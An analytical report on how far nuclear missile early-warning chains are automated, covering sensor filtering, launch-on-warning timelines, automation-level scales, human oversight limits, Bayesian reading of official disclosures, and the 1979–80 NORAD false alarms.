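# Automation in Nuclear Early-Warning Systems and What Official Disclosures Reveal About It

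## How missile warning works and where people act in it

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a state uses to detect missile launches and report them to its leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. Russia inherited the Soviet network, and China now has warning satellites and large radars of its own. Early warning is the first part of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), all the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American version. They describe an "always/never" requirement for the whole system, under which a president's launch order must always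 get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

Computers do much of the work of missile warning, but governments rarely say how much. Outsiders have to infer this from accident inquiries, the recollections of retired officers, a few released documents, contracts, and what rival intelligence services choose to publish. Interpreting this evidence takes some knowledge of the warning chain, the sequence of sensing, detection, tracking, classification, release of a message, assessment, and the leader's decision. A machine may perform one step alone and only assist with the next, so each step has its own degree of automation.

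### What the sensors detect

A large missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. While burning, they emit hundreds of kilowatts of short-wave infrared, according to *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. A satellite can detect this from geosynchronous orbit, 22,300 miles up, where it stays over one point on the Earth. The position and brightness of the plumes show almost immediately how many missiles were launched, roughly where they came from, and probably what types they are. Several more minutes of observation show roughly where they are headed. After the engines stop, the missile is cold and coasts through space without a plume to track.

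The Earth is bright in infrared too, mostly because clouds reflect sunlight, which makes missiles harder to detect. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how the older American satellites, the Defense Support Program series, filter out this background. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the face of the Earth, and each reading covers a square roughly a kilometre wide. The detectors respond only to narrow bands that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the glare from low clouds. Electronics on board subtract the slowly changing background, compare the remainder with a preset threshold, and send down only the readings that exceed it. Comparing these with readings of the same square ten seconds earlier and later removes most of the remaining false signals,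 because a missile, unlike a glint, will usually have moved to another square.

Before a person looks at a screen, a machine has already picked out what counts as a signal and filtered out the rest, with no human involvement. Forden and colleagues report that Russian engineers apparently chose to do nearly all the processing on the ground, which preserves a detailed record of the background. Whether the processing happens on the satellite or on the ground, people check the data only after it has been filtered automatically.

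Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it can track a missile without detecting its heat. However, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that radars near the United States would provide their first information perhaps 15 minutes after launch. Although this information comes late, radar predicts impact points precisely enough to show which missile fields or cities are in danger. Modern warning radars steer their beams electronically, in millionths of a second, and can follow many objects while searching for more. According to the U.S. Space Force's public fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars*, computers distinguish types of vehicle and calculate launch and impact points. The fact sheet calls the operation "semi-automatic" and lists several jobs for trained staff, including a final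 check on whether a warning is valid.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the central United States. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a missile from a submarine close to the coast could reach the same region in 8 to 15 minutes, and a coastal target such as Washington in 5 to 10.

### One launch, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for a Russian land-based attack in which the president responds before the warheads land. The timetable is an outsider's reconstruction, though Blair had worked inside the system as an American missile launch officer.

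About one minute after launch, a satellite detects the missile's plume and its data go at once to warning teams at several command posts, where people enter the chain. Iran's attack of January 2020, when it fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at US and allied forces in Iraq, provides some evidence of what these people do. The crew at the satellite ground station in Colorado described that night in an interview for C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021). Their commander said that the satellites only collect infrared photons and that the team interprets them. No siren went off. The crew recognised the class of missile and its direction of flight, and a lieutenant passed on the warning in what he called a simple phone call. A person therefore released the warning, meaning sent it on to its recipients, while the messages that followed were fairly automated.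 In remarks reported by CBS News, a general later credited the warning officer with detecting the launch, working out who was under threat and releasing the warning. This is fair praise, but it credits the officer with a good deal that sensors and software had done.

By minute four in Blair's timetable, the warning teams must rate their confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. The teams sit at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command, and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Judging whether a reported event is a real attack, and on what, is called attack assessment. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how it worked in the 1980s. Sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically, the command director there contacted sensor sites around the world, and a radar operator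 could add a personal estimate of whether the report was valid.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to set out the threat and the options. Ground radars detect the incoming missiles between minutes 10 and 15, computers refine the predicted impact points, and the warning teams confirm the attack. The president has until about minute 17 to choose. Staff at the Pentagon check the president's identity by code and transmit the order by minute 20. Missile crews authenticate the order, and U.S. missiles begin leaving their silos at minute 22. The first Russian warheads arrive at about minute 27.

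The division between computers that count, track and extrapolate and people who approve each step is less clear than this account suggests. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that generates an alert when data cross preset thresholds, calculates trajectories and time to impact, and flags whatever is most urgent. Analysts verify the output, but an analyst with three minutes can check only a limited amount of it.

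The sources also disagree about when a second sensor must confirm a warning. Saltini and her co-authors write that the American system triggers an alert only after two independent sensors have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, the president is on the line before any radar has detected anything. The 1985 article falls between these accounts, saying that no significant action is taken without a second source unless early evidence from one source is substantial. Perhaps the rule restricts what officers may conclude more than whom they may telephone. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* supports this reading, since it describes a military instruction that uses the second sensor to set an event's threat level.

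### Why the minutes matter

The time pressure comes from the option of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before its warheads explode. American documents often use the near-synonym "launch under attack". Missile silos do not move and an attacker knows where they are, so a state that fears losing them can either build something harder to hit or plan to launch the missiles before they are hit. When the Office of Technology Assessment compared ways of protecting a new missile, it found that relying on launch under attack would be far cheaper, costing billions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

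Better sensors made launch on warning practical. The first American long-range warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, which the National Security Archive calls enough for a rudimentary capability, and the satellites of the early 1970s made that capability more robust. A 1975 RAND study, listed in the Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), estimated that land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision, which uses up part of the attacking missiles' half-hour flight time.

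The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites analysts who estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to deliberate. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. Blair's timetable can produce both estimates, because a president who starts deliberating on satellite evidence at minute 10 has seven minutes, while one who waits for radar evidence until minute 15 has two. The timetable does not work for submarine-launched missiles, which could hit Washington at about the time the briefing would begin.

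According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of prompt launch point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president without the option would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that the president can always wait, and that no president would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Nobody has tested that prediction about how a person would behave under extreme stress, with only minutes to decide. The Office of Technology Assessment raised a harder objection to the critics' argument, which is that waiting might not improve the information. Once warheads start landing, communications fail, and the sensor data from the first few minutes could be the best anyone has for a long time.

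Launch on warning also creates a constant temptation to automate, because any time people take reduces the time left to launch. The Office of Technology Assessment listed several logical possibilities without endorsing any. In one, the president would choose a set of responses in advance, and crews would carry them out unless the president intervened. The responses could even be "wired into" the missile force.

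### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a missed attack is a real one that triggers no warning. Raising the detection threshold makes false alarms less likely but missed attacks more likely, and an invented example shows how steep this tradeoff is. Suppose that background readings average 100 units of brightness and missile plumes average 150, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

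| Threshold | Background readings that pass, per 100,000 | Missiles missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2,275 | 1 |
| 130 | 135 | 23 |
| 140 | 3 | 159 |

Raising the threshold from 120 to 140 eliminates nearly all the false signals but causes the system to miss about one missile in six. No threshold brings both false signals and missed missiles to zero.

Taking more time can reduce both false alarms and missed missiles. With a threshold of 125 and a single look, 621 background readings in 100,000 would pass and 6 missiles in 1,000 would escape. If the computer waits for a second scan and averages two looks whose random errors are unrelated, the scatter shrinks by a factor of about 1.4, and the figures drop to 20 in 100,000 and 0.2 in 1,000. Designers of real systems have made similar trade-offs. The American satellites observe in absorption bands, which protect them from cloud glare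 but also hide a missile until it is 10 to 15 kilometres up. Forden and colleagues estimate that this delays detection of most intercontinental missiles by about a minute.

The right threshold for issuing a warning depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would do, which engineers cannot determine from sensor data. For troops in Iraq, a false alarm meant a needless run to a bunker, and the officer who phoned in the 2020 warning said that speed mattered most. A false alarm could do far more harm if it reached a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, because no state has yet attacked another with nuclear missiles.

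### Why two sensors are better than one

The standard protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two sensors that work on different physical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives infrared satellites and radar as the typical pair. A cloud that glints in infrared does not return a radar echo like a warhead's, and a radar fault produces no heat for the satellites to detect.

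Checking infrared warnings against radar makes false alarms much rarer if the two systems' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other no more likely. Suppose each system falsely indicates an attack during one hour in every 1,000, or about once in six weeks. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong in the same hour once in 1,000 × 1,000 hours, which is about 114 years. Now suppose that one in every hundred infrared false alarms comes from a fault that corrupts both channels, such as one in a computer that handles both sets of data. The interval falls from 114 years to about ten, even though the two systems detect missiles by different physical means.

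The Office of Technology Assessment expected such faults to come mainly from human error. Electronic systems tend to fail randomly, it argued, and random failures seldom look like a plausible attack, especially the same attack on several sensors. People make structured errors, such as loading the wrong tape into a computer and starting a simulated attack by mistake. Equipment has little ability to correct that kind of error, and data that enter the chain behind the sensors can look as if they came from both sets of sensors.

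Sensor fusion, in which a computer combines data from several sensors into one track or verdict, can weaken independence in a similar way. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* makes this criticism of Chinese efforts. Whether the criticism is right in a given case depends on whether the system keeps the separate readings so that someone can compare them.

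Dual phenomenology has drawbacks even when it works. If each sensor catches 98 attacks in 100 and both must detect an attack to confirm it, the pair catches about 96. The rule also delays confirmation until the slower sensor reports. And it doesn't prevent a harmless rocket from being mistaken for an attack, because the rocket's hot plume and solid body will register correctly on both sensors.

### Why states hide the details, and why they show some

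An enemy who knew a warning system's thresholds, delays and gaps in coverage could plan around them. Major General Deanna Burt refused to tell C4ISRNET how long the 2020 warning took, saying that exact timelines and limitations would help the enemy. The Defense Support Program was so sensitive that its existence stayed an official secret for many years after the first launch in 1970, and the general public learned of it only during the Gulf War of 1991. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Washington might also prefer not to state a complete doctrine, to keep Soviet planners uncertain, and that those planners would have to take even a rumour of hidden sensors into account.

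Total secrecy would defeat part of the purpose, though, because warning deters a surprise attack only if the rival believes it works. Legislatures also want to know what they are paying for, allies want to know that someone is watching, and armed services want credit for their successes. So the US Space Force publishes profiles of its warning officers, and the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* is based on a rare visit to the Colorado base.

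These voluntary disclosures describe people in more detail than machines, and their numbers tend to come without a baseline. The 2020 crew responded "within half of the required time", but the Space Force did not release the required time. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official profile of one officer, credits her with helping to cut processing timelines by more than 38 percent during an Iranian attack in October 2024. Outsiders cannot convert that to seconds without the starting figure, nor can they tell how much of the saving came from the crew and how much from the software.

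## How to describe automation and infer it from partial evidence

Comparing warning systems requires a measure that rates the automation of each step separately, and a method for judging how strongly a contract, a memoir or an official statement supports one reading of a system over another. Engineers developed the measure for quite different machines. The method is ordinary probability, which intelligence analysts have used since at least the 1970s.

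### Ten levels and four functions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, at a time when computers were starting to take over parts of the operator's work. In one experimental program at MIT, the arm gripped a nut, turned it, tugged, and kept turning until a force reading showed that the nut had come free. The operator set the task and could press a stop button, but did not guide each movement. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes this arrangement well, so Sheridan and Verplank created a ten-level scale of automation. The table uses the slightly different wording that Sheridan and two colleagues adopted in 2000.

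| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then tells the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and tells the person only on request |
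| 9 | Carries it out and tells the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

For a warning system, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when an operator freezes or has left the room. At level 5 the system waits for approval, whereas at level 6 it proceeds unless someone vetoes the action in time.

The scale mainly describes choosing and acting, but a machine can do a great deal before anyone faces a choice. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In air traffic control, for example, radar can collect aircraft positions, one program can predict that two aircraft will pass too close, and another can recommend a turn,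 while only the controller speaks to the pilot. Machines then do nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, some of the choosing, and none of the acting.

Specialists disagree about how much such scales are worth. Jamieson and Skraaning accept a colleague's criticism that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan himself, in a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, doubts that anyone can make a science of dividing work between people and machines. He expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. These are serious objections to using a level to predict how well a system will perform, but weaker objections to using it to describe who does what. A "7" at some step can record that the machine acts before the operator hears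 of it, but it can't be used to predict whether a tired officer would notice a mistake.

### The warning chain, step by step

The four functions and ten levels describe the American warning chain roughly as follows. No official source assigns these levels, so they are estimates from the public descriptions by Forden and colleagues, the Space Force, Blair, the 2020 warning crew, and Saltini and colleagues.

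| Step | Function | What machines do | What people do | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and detection | Acquiring | Filter out the background and send down only readings above a threshold | Set the threshold beforehand | 9 |
| Tracking | Analysing | Calculate launch point, course and impact point | Watch the result | 7 |
| Classification | Analysing | Sort events by preset rules and raise an alert | Recognise the missile type, check the alert | 4 to 7 |
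| Release | Choosing and acting | Pass on follow-up messages | Send the first warning, in 2020 by telephone | 1 for the first warning, 5 or more afterwards |
| Attack assessment | Analysing and choosing | Combine the data feeds and characterise the threat | Rate their confidence in the attack | 3 to 4 |
| Leader's decision | Choosing | Present options and their consequences | Choose | 2 to 3 |

The entry for detection is level 9 because a satellite's filter discards most readings and transmits the rest, so the machine informs people only when its own rule is met. This rating may look odd, since people don't usually think of a filter as making decisions.

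Much of the detail about the later steps comes from Saltini and colleagues. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system brings American warning data together, and its software combines the raw feeds and characterises possible threats. Other programs at the command centres show leaders their options under time pressure. Once the president has decided, pre-programmed software can compose the authenticated order, so composing the order is automated at about level 5.

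The ranges in the table reflect what outsiders do not know. On classification, for example, Saltini and colleagues emphasise the software, while the crew of 2020 emphasised the people. Both accounts may be correct, because software can attach a label and an experienced operator can then reach the same one independently. Averaging the last column would hide this uncertainty and make a system with automatic sensors and careful human assessment look the same as one in which people watch the sky and a computer releases the warning.

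Heavy automation early in the chain still matters when the final decision involves little automation. The president chooses freely, but from a picture that filters and tracking software have already shaped. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* mainly argues that AI spread across NC3 may give leaders false confidence in that picture. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, which has its own scale of AI autonomy, raises a similar concern. At the scale's second level, software only ranks options and predicts outcomes, but the way it frames them already begins to affect what commanders perceive before they deliberate.

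### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

Public debate mostly uses simpler terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the US Defense Department's 2012 definition puts a person "in the loop" when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the machine can proceed without their input. In a fully automated system, people are "out of the loop". On the ten-level scale, "in the loop" covers levels 1 to 5, "on the loop" corresponds to level 6, and "out of the loop" covers levels 7 to 10. Level 7 is debatable because a person who is told immediately may still be able to stop what follows.

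The terms "in the loop," "on the loop," and "out of the loop" suit weapons that select targets. A warning system has no targets to engage, and its chain contains several loops. A person may be in the loop that ends with the president's decision, on the loop that releases a warning, and out of the loop that filters infrared readings, all at the same time. An analyst of early warning therefore learns little of what they want to know from a state's claim that it keeps a human in the loop. Two states could both truthfully make that claim even if an officer approves each warning in one and software alerts the head of state directly in the other.

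Governments and officers don't use these terms consistently either. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that countries understand "human control" differently. It may mean a person in the loop, a person on the loop, or some other arrangement. The US officers in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* insisted in 2025 that people must always be in the loop or at least on it. This wording blurs the difference between a system that needs a person's consent to act and one that acts unless a person objects. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

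The word "autonomous" needs the same care. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls a system supervised when it works while a person oversees it, and fully autonomous when it works without supervision for a period of time. By that definition, a satellite's filter is fully autonomous between adjustments, which is much less alarming than the phrase suggests.

The term "artificial intelligence" does not indicate a level of automation either. Horowitz and colleagues point out that militaries have used programs built from hand-written if-then rules in nuclear operations for decades. Such a program can operate at level 9, while a modern neural network, which learns patterns from data, can operate at level 4 and only make recommendations. The technique affects how a system fails, but it does not determine whether a person must approve the output. Hand-written rules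 do badly in situations their programmers did not foresee, and a neural network's errors are harder to explain.

### The power to stop a message and the means to use it

Suppose that software sends a warning to the capital unless a duty officer objects within 30 seconds. The officer needs 10 seconds to read the screen and another 60 to telephone a radar site. The officer has the authority to stop any false alarm but has time to stop only those that look wrong on the screen, because checking the others requires a call that would end 40 seconds after the deadline. If designers extend the limit to 90 seconds, the arrangement stays at level 6, but the officer has time to make the call.

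Requiring approval does not remove the problem. At level 5 the same officer may hold a message back as long as necessary, but if commanders expect an answer in 30 seconds, every extra check counts as a delay in warning the country. The officer must then either approve without checking or be late. An adequate description of a human check therefore includes, along with the level, how much time is left after the machines have finished, whether the person sees any information that did not come through the same computer, what happens if the person does nothing, and what consequences the person would face for a wrong refusal.

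Engineers knew this problem well by the early 1980s. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs that combined very high responsibility with "very little to do". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask the person to check its work and take over when conditions are abnormal. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little recent practice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, further weakens this check.

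*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) applies a similar argument to newer software. If an AI system works faster than people can follow, or seems to have better information than they do, operators may end up only observing its decisions even though they keep their authority. For the same reason, Saltini and Pan (War on the Rocks, 2024) think that preventing an AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

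More automation can also strengthen a human check. If a computer calculates a missile's track in 5 seconds where a team with plotting tables needed 45, the officer who decides whether to release the warning gains 40 seconds for a telephone call. Horowitz and colleagues list extra time for decision-makers in a crisis among the benefits of well-applied automation. So highly automated tracking can give the officer more real control over release, provided that commanders let the officer keep the saved time instead of demanding a faster warning.

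### Evidence that separates two explanations

Saltini writes that states classify most information on their NC3 systems and that some speculation about the role of AI is inevitable. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they "connected the dots" between open sources. Su and colleagues note that NC3 in China refers mainly to software for technical command-and-control systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. Even two frank descriptions of "NC3" might therefore describe different things. Saltini also sees no simple way to verify a promise that humans will have the final say.

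Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it would be more likely to turn up if the first were true than if the second were, so it isn't enough to collect everything that fits a favoured explanation. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, made this point in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) with a medical example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to show which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause fever. Heuer recommended listing the rival hypotheses, comparing each item of evidence with all of them, and giving little weight to items that fit every one.

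Partnerships between AI companies and the US government show official interest in AI for nuclear matters, but they hardly help to establish whether a warning system contains a cutting-edge model. Saltini and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with three US nuclear weapons laboratories and Anthropic's classified work with the government on evaluating a model's nuclear risks. After reviewing such developments, they judge it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. However, the laboratories would have reasons to test these models whether or not anyone was putting them into NC3.

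Bayes' rule states the principle exactly. Let A and B be two rival hypotheses and E a piece of evidence. The probability of A given E is P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E), where P(E | A) means the chance of seeing E if A is true. The same formula holds for B. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

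The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, recommended this form of the rule to colleagues in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972).

### A worked example

A hypothetical state's warning system works in one of two ways. Under hypothesis A, software sends warnings to the capital without anyone's approval. Under hypothesis B, a duty officer must approve each one. An analyst initially thinks B is three times as likely as A, then finds three pieces of evidence. All numbers in this example are invented.

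| Evidence | Chance of seeing it under A | Chance under B | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A to B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister praises the system's "modern technology" | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| The defence ministry seeks software that sends alerts "without operator input" | 30% | 5% | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| An officer who retired before that purchase recalls approving every warning | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 1.5 to 1 |

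The minister's praise doesn't change the odds, since ministers praise both kinds of system. The request for software changes them a good deal but isn't conclusive, because a ministry might want such software for exercises or as a reserve. The officer's memory concerns the system before the change, so it lowers the probability of A only from 67 percent to 60, even though it sounds like direct proof of B. If the officer had served after the new software arrived, the chance of that testimony under A might be 10 percent instead of 30. The ratio would then be one quarter, and the odds of A would fall to 1 to 2, making human approval more likely.

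Suppose a newspaper then reports the ministry's request. Once the request is public, a journalist will probably write about it under either hypothesis, so the correct ratio for the article is close to 1. An analyst who treats the article as independent evidence would mistakenly multiply by six again and arrive at 12 to 1, or 92 percent.

The starting odds matter too. Someone who began at 1 to 12 would reach only 1 to 2 after the same request for software. Reasonable people can differ on where to start, but research on why states automate gives some guidance. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to tolerate riskier automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. That is a reason to start somewhat higher for a country with few, vulnerable missiles than for one with a large fleet of hidden submarines, but this general expectation cannot replace evidence about the particular system.

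Nobody has measured the likelihoods for any real warning system, so a calculation to two decimal places would make guesses look more precise than they are. The rule is still useful without numbers because applying it requires the analyst to consider how probable the same sentence, contract or silence would be if the rival explanation were true.

### Reading a disclosure

Intelligence services already have standards for part of this work. Under US Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, analysts should consider the age of their information and a source's access, motivation and possible bias. NATO forces grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6, and reserve the best credibility grade for information that independent sources confirm. Analysts have also long distinguished what a state can do from what it intends or actually does.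 The tests below for wording, silence and stated times were worked out for the cases that follow, not taken from any such standard, although Heuer also advised analysts to consider what evidence is missing.

Evidence of capability is usually easier to find than evidence of practice. A technical paper shows that somebody has thought of a method, and a contract shows that somebody has paid for it, but neither shows that officers have switched the system on or that commanders let it act without approval. Evidence that a state lacks a function supports a much stronger inference, since the state cannot be using it.

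Saltini and colleagues rely on thin evidence when they infer that the next version of the Network Tactical Common Data Link will probably include AI for combining sensor data and supporting decisions. The US Navy is still developing this system, which shares surveillance data among ships, aircraft and other platforms in real time. They acknowledge that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not explicitly mention AI, and they base their forecast on the system's specifications, a general's statements and hints in a policy document. The forecast may well be right, but the evidence concerns what the Pentagon wants in general. It cannot show what this data link does, let alone what part it would play in a missile warning.

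Vague descriptions of automation reveal little and are hard to prove false. The Space Force's description of its radars as "semi-automatic" would fit almost any level from 2 to 6. A statement is more useful if it names the step, who or what performs it, and the condition for moving on. For example, "the duty officer must approve each message before transmission" places release at level 5 or below. Such a statement is also riskier to make, since a leak or a later inquiry could prove it false. Specific wording can still mislead if it describes one step accurately and leaves readers to assume that the others work the same way.

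A disclosure also describes a system as it was on a particular date, which may be years before publication. Even recent statements go out of date. In February 2025 Saltini wrote that no specific official source tied AI to the nuclear domain, even in the United States, the most transparent of the five recognised nuclear powers. The following month, US Strategic Command's annual statement to Congress included a section on NC3 and AI for the first time, as Saltini and colleagues record.

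A speaker's motive matters because it affects how likely they are to make a statement under each hypothesis. A contractor wants to sell, a veteran may want credit, and a defence ministry describing a rival may want a larger budget. Their statements can still be true, but they might say much the same thing under either hypothesis, which pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. For the same reason, statements against the speaker's interest carry more weight. A service has little to gain from inventing a story that its computer sent out a false warning.

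A second source, like a second sensor, helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Three articles that rest on one anonymous official count as one source. An accident report and a procurement record corroborate each other better because different people wrote them for different purposes, so a mistake in one is unlikely to reappear in the other.

A source's silence about something is useful evidence only when the source would probably have mentioned it if it were true. If a government whose officers approve every warning would publish that fact one time in five, and a government without such a rule would never claim to have one, then silence has a probability of 80 percent with the rule and 100 percent without it. That ratio of 1.25 barely changes the odds. If an inquiry with full access to the records would mention an automatic release nine times in ten when there had been one,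 its silence is ten times as likely when there had not. BAE's silence about AI falls somewhere between these cases. Companies like to advertise AI, so its absence from the sales material is slight evidence that the product does not use it, but secrecy rules could also explain the omission, and the material does not cover future versions.

Stated times can rule out some kinds of human involvement, which is the main use for the Pentagon's figures on China. Suppose a state claims to warn its command post within 90 seconds of a launch. If the satellite can't see the missile for the first 40 seconds, three scans at ten-second intervals take another 20, and computing and transmission take 5, people have at most 25 seconds. That is enough time to press an "approve" button, but not to telephone a radar site and discuss the answer. If the clock starts at detection instead of launch, people have up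 to 65 seconds, and the call becomes possible. An analyst also has to know whether 90 seconds is a record, an average or a design target. A long interval is weaker evidence than a short one, because slow communications could account for it without any human involvement.

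## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On four days between November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers sent American command posts false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Newspapers soon reported three of them, and investigators then had to explain in public how NORAD assembled its warning messages, which governments had little reason to disclose voluntarily. Senators Hart and Goldwater conducted the Senate's inquiry and reported on it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed with *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has since published internal memos that their writers did not expect the public to read.

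### The conference ladder

Four command posts jointly judged warnings: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and an alternate centre in Maryland. When a launch seemed possible, their duty officers discussed it in a missile display conference. Any of the four could call one, according to *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. NORAD's commander ended the conference by judging whether North America faced a threat.

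If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one. According to a February 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD rated its confidence medium or high.

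Marsh obtained yearly counts from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

About 95 percent of the 18,795 display conferences were routine. Many of these dealt with harmless events or with changes to the sensors' position or settings, so they should not be counted as alarms that people dismissed. The other 999 concerned possible threats. If each threat assessment conference grew out of one of these, people ended 993 of them, or 99.4 percent, at the display conference stage and the remaining six at the threat assessment stage.

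The machines passed on far more alerts than they needed to, and people dismissed nearly all of them. An alert at this stage prompted the duty officers to judge whether the threat was real. Software that escalated every possible threat by itself would have summoned senior officers almost three times a week. Engineers would presumably have raised its threshold to avoid that, making it more likely to miss real launches.

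The 99.4 percent figure still overstates how much judgment people exercised. According to a background note for President Carter, also published by the National Security Archive, duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because the missiles were heading in harmless directions, which computers had calculated. The officers had the authority to decide, but once they read that a missile was flying away from the United States, they had little left to judge.

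The trend over time is also easy to misread. Conferences on possible threats rose sixfold, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and revised criteria for calling a conference. Through 1980 there were six threat assessment conferences for 340 possible threats. At that rate there would have been eleven or twelve more from 1981 through 1983, but there were none. Marsh describes a change of procedure that could explain this without any improvement in the machines. When NORAD's staff called a sensor site and it had detected nothing, the commander would now probably stop the process there.

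### 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m., command post screens showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, lists all four posts as receiving it. The attack looked realistic because it came from software designed to simulate a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its new computer system, and the simulated data had got into the live warning computers. The system then distributed the data automatically, so the matching screens at the four posts looked like corroboration but all came from the same error.

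Officers convened a threat assessment conference at once. The warning centre was in contact with American radar sites, which Wright says detected no missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the scare lasted six minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the outset, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). By the time they were certain, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert.

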